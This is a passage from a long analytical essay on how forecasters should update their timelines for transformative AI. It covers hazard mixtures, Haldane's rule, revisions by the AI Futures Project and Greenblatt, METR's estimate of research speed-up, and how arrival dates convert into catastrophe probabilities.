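| 2027 | 42% | 34% | 24% | 14.8% |
| 2031 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 7.9% |
| 2036 | 4% | 44% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 2046 | Under 1% | 32% | 67% | 2.3% |

Over ten years, her probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next year falls by three quarters. The hazard under each hypothesis stays the same, so the whole drop comes from changes in how much she believes each one.

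"Missing pieces" gains weight for seven years, peaks at 45% at the end of 2033, and then declines. A year without transformative AI raises a hypothesis's weight only if its hazard is lower than the average for the whole mixture. "Missing pieces" has a hazard of 6%, and the average starts at 16.9%. By the end of 2033 the average has dropped below 6%, so each further year without arrival lowers the hypothesis's weight.

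### Why the average falls

The yearly fall has a simple formula. If H is the probability of arrival next year and V is the variance of the hazards (a measure of how far apart they are, taking the weights into account), then a year without arrival lowers H by:

V / (1 − H)

At the end of 2026, V is 0.0175 and H is 0.169, so H falls by 0.0175/0.831, or 2.1 percentage points, to 14.8%. V is a variance and can't be negative, so the hazard of a mixture of constant hazards can never rise. It stays level only if all the hypotheses have the same hazard. The Lindy effect for a constant but unknown hazard is the same result with infinitely many hypotheses.

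Statisticians have known this since at least 1963, when Frank Proschan used it to explain puzzling records of failures in aircraft air-conditioning systems. Each plane's system failed at a constant rate, but the rates differed between planes, so the combined records seemed to show equipment that improved with age. In 1979 the demographer James Vaupel and his colleagues applied the idea to human populations. Frail people tend to die first, which leaves hardier survivors, so a population's death rate rises more slowly with age than the risk to any one person in it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that if every member of a mixture has a constant or falling hazard, the mixture's hazard doesn't rise.

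The planes and the people in these cases really did vary, but AI has only one future. The variety is in the forecaster's beliefs, and the wait weeds out her more optimistic hypotheses.

### Two explanations for the same wait

A second forecaster might believe a single hypothesis, under which the hazard itself falls. He thinks researchers try their most promising ideas first, so he puts the annual chance of success at 16.9% in the first year, 7.9% after five years of failure and 4.1% after ten. If his hazard matches the mixture's in every year, the two forecasters give the same probability to every arrival date. The likelihood ratio between them is then always 1, so neither a long wait nor an arrival can show which of them was right.

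Zhao found the same problem in research on how AI agents fail. METR plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human would need for it. In 2025 Ord suggested that agents have a constant hazard of failure per minute of human task time. In 2026 he concluded from better-fitting curves that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow from the curves, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, a standard fit produced a Weibull shape of 0.53, which would normally mean a steeply falling hazard. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

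If an AI agent runs each task more than once, the agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all runs succeed on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, the results for five frontier models in an older release suggested that the hazard doesn't fall, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

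A forecaster can't rerun the history of AI research to test the two explanations, so she has to choose between them on other grounds. Her choice affects how she can respond to later evidence. Suppose that after ten years without arrival, a discovery convinces everyone that today's methods had been nearly sufficient. The forecaster with the mixture can go back to "Nearly there" and raise her probability for the next year from 4.1% to 30%, but the forecaster who thinks the good ideas have run out has no such hypothesis to return to.

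### This decade or much later

Other forecasters think the hazard rises for a few years and then drops. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has held versions of this view for several years. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) saw reason to expect powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if companies could keep scaling up language models and getting better, more general performance. Otherwise, it seemed likely to take much longer.

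By June 2025 he had an earlier deadline. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) he wrote of AGI that "It's either this decade or bust." He argued that progress had come from increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, power and money would end this growth around 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest improvements, so the yearly probability of AGI would fall sharply. He admitted that "bust" exaggerated this drop. He also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032, after the decade ends.

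The phrase was not new: Rose-Hulman's 2024 course slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1*, show "this decade or bust" in a section heading. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A milder and more recent version appears in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. The author expects the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028. Since investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, he thinks we will probably either reach AGI by around then or see progress slow significantly. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

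For example, a forecaster might give 50% weight to "This decade", under which transformative AI is certain to arrive by the end of 2030 and equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2030. The hazard under this hypothesis therefore rises each year, from 25% to 33%, 50% and then 100%. The other 50% goes to "Much later", which has a constant hazard of 2% a year.

| End of | Weight on "This decade" | Arrival next year | Median arrival |
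|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 13.5% | 2030 |
| 2027 | 43% | 15.6% | 2034 |
| 2028 | 34% | 18.4% | 2042 |
| 2029 | 21% | 22.6% | 2052 |
| 2030 | 0% | 2.0% | 2065 |

Each year without transformative AI makes the "This decade" hypothesis less likely. But the forecaster's probability of arrival in the following year keeps rising, because the yearly chance of arrival under that hypothesis grows faster than the hypothesis loses weight. At the end of 2029, she should be more worried about the next year than ever before, and should also expect to wait until the 2050s. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived a year later, the deadline has passed, and her probability of arrival in the following year drops by more than 90%.

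The sudden drop comes from the sharp deadline, which nobody really believes in. If she thinks the deadline is equally likely to fall at the end of 2030, 2031 or 2032, her probability for the next year peaks at 17% and takes three years to fall to 2%. But she has to choose this range in advance. Someone who named 2030 and adds two years when 2030 ends has replaced the failed hypothesis with a new one, and has given the new one the probability that the old one should have lost.

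Some people reject the premises. A critic in Lawfare, a website about national security and law, wrote that Aschenbrenner's case for this decade depends on several "load-bearing leaps of faith". In a comment on Patel's essay, someone who had worked on *AI 2027* argued instead that once AI writes code better than any human, research will speed up so much that on-the-job learning will follow within months. If so, the hazard before the deadline would be higher, but a quiet 2030 would also be stronger evidence against the fast hypothesis.

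A forecaster can also set the deadline in computing power instead of years. Davidson considered a range from the computing needed to run a human brain for a couple of weeks to the computing needed to evolve one. The range spans 20 tenfold increases, and he gave each a 4% chance of being the one that produced AGI, leaving 20% for amounts above the range. If the first 19 failed, the twentieth's chance would rise from 4% to 4/24, or 17%. This approach gave AGI a 15% to 29% chance by 2036, depending on spending, more than his other methods gave.

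His main formula, based on virtual successes and failed trials, can't represent a deadline like this. Its hazard always falls, so it can make success likely by the end of the range only by making it very likely near the start. If AGI can't arrive below 10²⁰ calculations and has a 90% chance of arriving by 10⁴⁰, the formula puts more than half the probability in the first three tenfold increases in computation. Anyone who believes in a deadline would do better to include a hypothesis with a rising hazard than to adjust one with a falling hazard.

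Forecasts with a long tail also tend to become vaguer when they fail. The AI Futures Project said in a blog reply that if a year's evidence made AI look further away, its forecasters might become less sure of the date and spread their uncertainty over many more years, partly because computing and human labour will grow more slowly later on.

### How much "never" should gain

Even under "Very hard", AI is certain to arrive if people keep trying for long enough. A forecaster who thinks it might never arrive needs to include a hypothesis with a hazard of zero and give it some weight at the start. Laplace's rule gives this hypothesis no weight, and updating can't raise a weight of zero.

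In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a correction, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* sets out in modern form. For a scientific law, he assigned 50% probability to the hypothesis that it holds without exception and 50% to Laplace's uniform prior, in which every possible rate of exceptions is equally likely. For AI, the "law" is that each year ends without AGI.

If AGI will never arrive, 70 years without it had a probability of 1. Under the uniform prior, the chance of failure was 1/2 in the first year, 2/3 in the second (given failure in the first), and so on up to 70/71:

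1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 70/71 = 1/71

The likelihood ratio is therefore 71, which raises the probability of "never" from 50% to 71/72, or 98.6%. The chance of AGI next year is 1/72 if AGI is possible and zero if it isn't, so the weighted average is 1/72², or about one in 5,200.

Nobody should believe this. As when Davidson combined Laplace's rule with a 20% weight on "impossible", "never" gains this much only because the uniform prior made early success so likely. A more sensible rival makes a huge difference. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/(1 + α), the likelihood ratio in favour of "never" after n failures is:

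1 + n/α

In Laplace's rule, α is 1. Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 corresponds to an α of 299, so 70 failures give a likelihood ratio of only 1.23.

| Chance of AGI in the first year, if possible | Chance of 70 failures, if possible | "Never", starting from 50% | "Never", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 98.6% | 95% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 63% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 55% | 24% |
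| 1/1000 | 93% | 52% | 21% |

A mixture that starts with equal weights on "never", the uniform prior and Davidson's 1/300 has weights of 55%, 0.8% and 44% after 70 failures. About two-thirds of the weight the uniform prior lost went to "never" and one-third to Davidson's estimate. In Haldane's mixture, all the weight the uniform prior lost went to "never" because it was the only other candidate.

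Haldane's rule works better for the kind of problem he had in mind, such as the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Before anyone checked, exceptions could have been common, so the long run of successes is strong evidence that there are none. AGI, however, was never likely to arrive in the first few years, so its absence then shows very little.

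Davidson used the same reasoning to choose his inputs. With a 20% starting weight on AGI being impossible and a first-year chance of 1/10, the failure to build AGI by 2020 raised that weight to 67%. He thought this was implausibly large, and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20 and a weak reason to prefer ones below 1/100. He also found that a first-year chance of 1/50 led to a 7.9% probability of AGI by 2036, while a chance of 1/10 led to only 5.9%. Beyond a certain point, raising the chance assumed for 1956 lowers the forecast made in 2020, because the years of failure shift so much weight to AGI being impossible.

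Waiting is also a very poor way to tell "never" from "Very hard". If "Very hard" has a hazard of 0.5% a year, it would take about 138 years without arrival to produce a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "never". Forecasters need other arguments to separate the two. For example, human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, which counts against a "never" that depends on a law of nature, though it doesn't rule out a permanent ban or the collapse of civilisation.

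### Forecasts that made AGI likely by now

The same method applies to a mixture of forecasting methods or experts. Davidson was unsure which first-year chance to use, so he tried giving equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights had become 7.4%, 36% and 56%. Reweighting lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. When all the candidates lay within his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, reweighting changed the answer by less than one percentage point, because none of them had made AGI by 2020 very likely. Reweighting also made little difference to methods that started counting failures late.

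Davidson insisted that the starting weights should ignore the failure to build AGI, since the reweighting already counts it. When he calculated the chance of AGI by 2100, he also reduced the weight of the optimistic methods further for each future year that might pass without it. A forecaster who projects today's weights forward unchanged will overestimate the chance of AGI over long periods. In the three-hypothesis example, fixed weights would keep the chance of arrival in the next year at 16.9% forever and imply an 84% chance of arrival within ten years, while the correct ten-year figure is 63%.

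In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that a mix of the 2023 forecasts of three experts, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable choice. All three forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. A forecaster can therefore compare how likely each forecast made it that the years since would pass without such AI, and shift weight towards the experts who expected a longer wait. Since 2023, however, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Anyone using the new forecasts should choose new weights, because each forecast now reflects much more than the passage of time.

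### When the right explanation is missing

Reweighting can only move belief between the hypotheses on the list. Suppose AI is very hard to build, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, but the forecaster has considered only "Nearly there" and "Missing pieces", weighted five to three as before.

| Years without arrival | Arrival next year, with all three hypotheses | Arrival next year, without "Very hard" |
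|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 6.1% |

After twenty years, the forecaster with the short list is more than 99% sure of "Missing pieces", but her probability for the next year is twelve times too high and can never fall below 6%. She has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but her near-certainty means only that "Missing pieces" is less wrong than "Nearly there".

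She could have caught the mistake by tracking the probability that her whole mixture had given to the wait. It gave ten years without arrival a 22% chance, twenty years 11% and forty years 3%. A probability as low as 3% is a good reason to look for something missing from the mixture, though it doesn't prove that anything is. This check can fail if the mixture includes "never". Haldane's mixture gave 70 years without AGI a 51% chance, which looks fine, even though the half that allowed for AGI had failed about as badly as it could. Checking each hypothesis separately as well can reveal such a failure.

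A missing hypothesis can also make a forecast too low. If every hypothesis on the list has a constant hazard, each year without arrival lowers the estimated chance of arrival in the next year. Someone with such a list would keep lowering their forecast through the late 2020s, even if the hazard were rising towards a deadline.

The simplest protection is to give some weight at the start to explanations that seem unlikely. In the example, a 10% starting weight on "Very hard" would have lowered the probability after twenty years from 6.1% to 3.4%. If the forecaster thinks of a new explanation only later, she should ask what weight she would have given it at the start, then update that weight on all the years that have passed. If she invents an explanation to fit the delay and then gives it a high weight because it fits, she counts the same evidence twice.

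## Weighing non-arrival against the year's other evidence

In the examples so far, the forecaster learned each year only whether transformative AI had arrived. A real forecaster also sees benchmark scores, company revenues and studies of how much AI speeds up research. This evidence can easily outweigh non-arrival. If a forecast gave the year only a 5% chance of arrival, non-arrival changes the forecast very little, but a surprising measurement can move its date by years. In 2026, some of the best-known forecasters moved their dates earlier even though the AI they were forecasting did not arrive that year.

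### One calculation for both

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two invented hypotheses, Fast and Slow. She writes down in advance how likely three possible outcomes for the year are under each hypothesis.

| Outcome | Chance under Fast | Chance under Slow | Likelihood ratio | New weight on Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| No arrival, rapid progress | 60% | 28% | 2.1 | 68% |
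| No arrival, little progress | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |

If she knew only that transformative AI hadn't arrived, the likelihood ratio would be 80/98, or 0.82, and the weight on Fast would fall from 50% to 45%. But if the year also brought rapid progress, the weight should rise to 68%, because rapid progress favours Fast more strongly than non-arrival counts against it.

If the year brings little progress, the 0.29 in the table's bottom row already includes the evidence from non-arrival. Multiplying it by another 0.82 for non-arrival would count that evidence twice and leave Fast with 19% instead of 22%. If the forecaster wants to take the evidence in two steps, she can apply the 0.82 first and then compare only years without arrival. Little progress happens in 25% of those years under Fast and 71% under Slow, a ratio of 0.35, and 0.82 × 0.35 gives 0.29.

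Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice when they extrapolate trends. A forecaster who extrapolates from what AI can do today has already assumed that transformative AI isn't here, so she shouldn't then push the resulting date back because another year has passed. Related benchmarks can be overcounted too. If one new training method raises five coding scores, and each score alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives 32, but the five scores together may justify little more than 2.

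### Greenblatt's update in 2025

Fast progress can count against a forecast of even faster progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains how Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast that August for when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
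| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Non-arrival explains very little of the drop. Even if Greenblatt had put a 2% chance on arrival in those first months of 2025, removing that 2% would have lowered the 25% only to 23/98, or 23.5%.

The rest came from measurements. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, fast enough that it might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of about 210. Progress was faster than before, but much slower than the hypothesis behind his early dates implied.

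He then reasoned that an early arrival would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which meant the length of tasks it could complete at that reliability had to double every 96 days. He gave this a 25% chance and thought going from there to full automation would probably take well over a year. The probability for 2033 fell less because steady progress also made the longer-run trend more believable.

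A commenter asked whether Greenblatt had reacted too strongly to one release, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as impressive as possible. This is a fair concern about GPT-5, but his doubling times also covered other models released that year.

Greenblatt later revised in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (software engineering tasks), he reported that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seemed to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected about 4 times. He took the error as a reason to think that AI was further along and improving faster than he had thought.

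### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its dates in both directions and explained why.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Later |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Earlier |
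| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Earlier |

The milestone changes twice, so the dates don't form a single series. An automated coder would come first, then a superhuman AI researcher, then AGI, which the group equates with TED-AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their forecasts in 2025 for several reasons. AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Greenblatt, and to around 2030 in November, when he said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median moved to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its forecasting model and saw evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools were slowing people down. It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model. Much of Lifland's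 revision therefore came from finding that the old calculations were wrong, which can happen in any year regardless of AI progress.

In April 2026 the evidence was mostly about coding. AI Futures Project added results for new AI models and adopted METR's revised set of tasks. It reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was also among the new results behind the faster trend, so it counted twice, which is legitimate only if the model was more useful than its measured time horizon suggested.

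By August the group had two more ways to forecast an automated coder, based on revenue and on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. The full model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI automates more coding, put his median earlier.

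Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate forecasters would, because one person guessed the inputs to all three methods and all three feed into the same model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

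### Grading the pace against a scenario

The group can also update by comparing events with its written scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario contains many dated predictions, so the group can measure how fast events are moving along the path it described. The pace for a prediction is the predicted time to reach some level divided by the actual time.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months, or roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

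In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's accuracy varied widely between predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

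To turn this into a date, the forecaster divides the scenario's timetable by the pace. The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and the human research workforce to slow, and adjusting for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

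After more data came in, the estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This evidence moved Kokotajlo's forecast earlier by only one month, because his other methods already gave similar dates.

Pace grading provides evidence sooner than waiting for arrival does. The group could see within a year that events were running behind the scenario, long before its most dramatic predictions came due. Predictions that specify a number and a date are also harder to reinterpret later.

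But the grade depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered that a worse measure. The August update also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Progress on SWE-bench had been slower than predicted, so part of the improvement may have come from changing which predictions were graded.

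Mistakes in the scenario also affect its grade. The graph of coding time horizons published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was progressing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, which is what the graph should have shown. Similarly, AI's effect on the speed of software research looked far behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that effect was when the scenario began.

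The most serious problem is that an average can hide the measurement that matters most. In August, reality was still behind the scenario on average. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's new estimate implied that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If AI research is about to become self-reinforcing, this measurement deserves far more weight than OpenAI's valuation.

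### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

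That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

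Even so, a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that training compute also drives progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

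### Keeping only the runs that match

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to filter its own model. The model's uncertain inputs include how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. In each run, the model draws a value for every input from a range the forecaster supplied and then simulates the future, and many runs together make a forecast.

Lifland and colleagues first used METR's findings to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. They then discarded the simulation runs that didn't match 1.7 in November 2026 and made a new forecast from the rest. This is the same conditioning as before, applied to whole simulated histories instead of arrival years.

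The measurement was surprising. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4% in August. In the runs that matched the measurement, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

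Non-arrival had almost no effect by comparison. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave about a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027. Removing that 10% would move his median at most a few months later, while the filter moved the forecast for a later milestone almost two years earlier.

Filtering can go wrong in several ways. It treats an uncertain measurement as exact, which matters most when the measurement is surprising. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to one of about 1.2. If METR would report what it did 60% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second, the probability of 1.7 should rise only to 20%:

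(4 × 60) / (4 × 60 + 96 × 10) = 20%

A filter would raise the probability to 100%. If METR would make such a mistake only 1% of the time, the correct probability would be 71%, so the forecaster has to judge how reliable METR's estimate is. Anthropic's redactions make that hard for outsiders.

When fewer than one in twenty-five of a model's runs match reality, the model is probably missing something, and the runs that do match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusions.

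The predicted dates also depend on how the runs are filtered. They moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months was slower than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

For these reasons the group compared the filtered forecast with simpler ones. Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. These methods are useful checks on the model, but they all rely heavily on Anthropic's data, so an error there could affect several of them.

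All the group's forecasters ended up expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that the evidence strongly supported earlier dates, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised. But he updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over research. The METR report was evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but a shortage could still limit progress later.

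How much a forecaster should revise also depends on what she has already counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving itself), made only minor changes. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz replied that people inside the companies had been predicting rapid acceleration for some time, and that six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A forecaster who had already revised because of that estimate should respond only to what METR added. Otherwise she would count evidence of acceleration twice, as others do with disappointments.

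### How far to trust the benchmark trends

Most of these revisions depend on benchmarks, especially METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and concluded that the abilities AI needs for research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

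METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing has held up well under checking. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly, although some estimates rest on few attempts and others on no successful attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. The check also couldn't rule out the possibility that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too.

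Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the trends in another way, by fitting curves to earlier results and testing how well they predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon. On those three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Companies haven't focused on those conditions in training.

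There are also good reasons to give the trends less weight. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from this range, where longer tasks were barely harder.

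Companies' own work is another test. Citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If agents succeed on about half of tasks that long, their time horizon on OpenAI's work is only a few hours. By contrast, Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores and estimated that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, even at the stricter 80% success rate.

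The forecaster can convert this kind of gap into a delay. If AI's time horizon on real work is always a fixed fraction of its horizon on benchmarks, real work lags benchmarks by the number of doublings needed to close the gap.

| Possible correction to the time horizon | Size | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human task times are consistently wrong (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times | 5 months |
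| AI companies' internal tasks are harder (Redwood Research) | 2 to 3 times | 4 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's own data at 80% success (Naam) | 33 times | 20 months |

Even the largest correction is less than two years if the gap stays the same size. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right, there is no fixed delay to add, and the trend is a poor guide to when AI could take over research. Greenblatt, who was comparing horizons at 50% success, thought the gap between METR's tasks and company work wasn't growing quickly.

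Naam's figures may exaggerate the gap. He discusses the objections that some internal tasks are impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If missing information or broken tools make more than a fifth of tasks impossible at every length, no AI can reach 80% success. But Naam is right that a forecast about real research should give a lot of weight to data from real research, and Anthropic has published less of that data than OpenAI.

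How much a forecaster should discount the trends therefore depends on the threshold. An automated coder mostly needs to do work that computers can check, so the trends are fairly direct evidence about when it will arrive. TED-AI must also match top experts at judgment, where METR found models much weaker. A forecaster should therefore give TED-AI a wider range of dates than an automated coder, even if the same measurements make both forecasts earlier.

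## Converting arrival dates into the probability of catastrophe

Once a forecaster has revised her arrival dates, she can work out what they imply for the probability of catastrophe. For each year in which transformative AI might arrive, she multiplies the probability of arrival by the conditional risk for that year, and then she adds up the results. A catastrophe might also come some time after arrival, so the full formula has a third factor:

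P(catastrophe by the end of year T) = Σ p(a) × c(a) × D(T − a)

The sum runs over every arrival year a up to T. Here p(a) is the probability of arrival in year a, c(a) is the probability that an arrival in that year eventually leads to catastrophe, and D(T − a) is the share of those catastrophes that happen by the end of year T. If catastrophe always comes in the year of arrival, D is 1 and can be ignored.

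The risk of catastrophe conditional on AI arriving may differ by arrival year, because whatever brings AI sooner can also change how dangerous it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but it can either raise or lower the risk once AGI exists.

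### The same risk in every year

The forty-year forecast spread an 80% chance of arrival evenly over 2027 to 2066. Suppose the conditional risk is 10% whichever year transformative AI arrives, and any catastrophe happens that same year.

| End of, if no arrival yet | Catastrophe by the end of 2066 | Catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 2% |
| 2036 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 2046 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

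Each figure is a tenth of the matching probability of arrival, after the usual rescaling.

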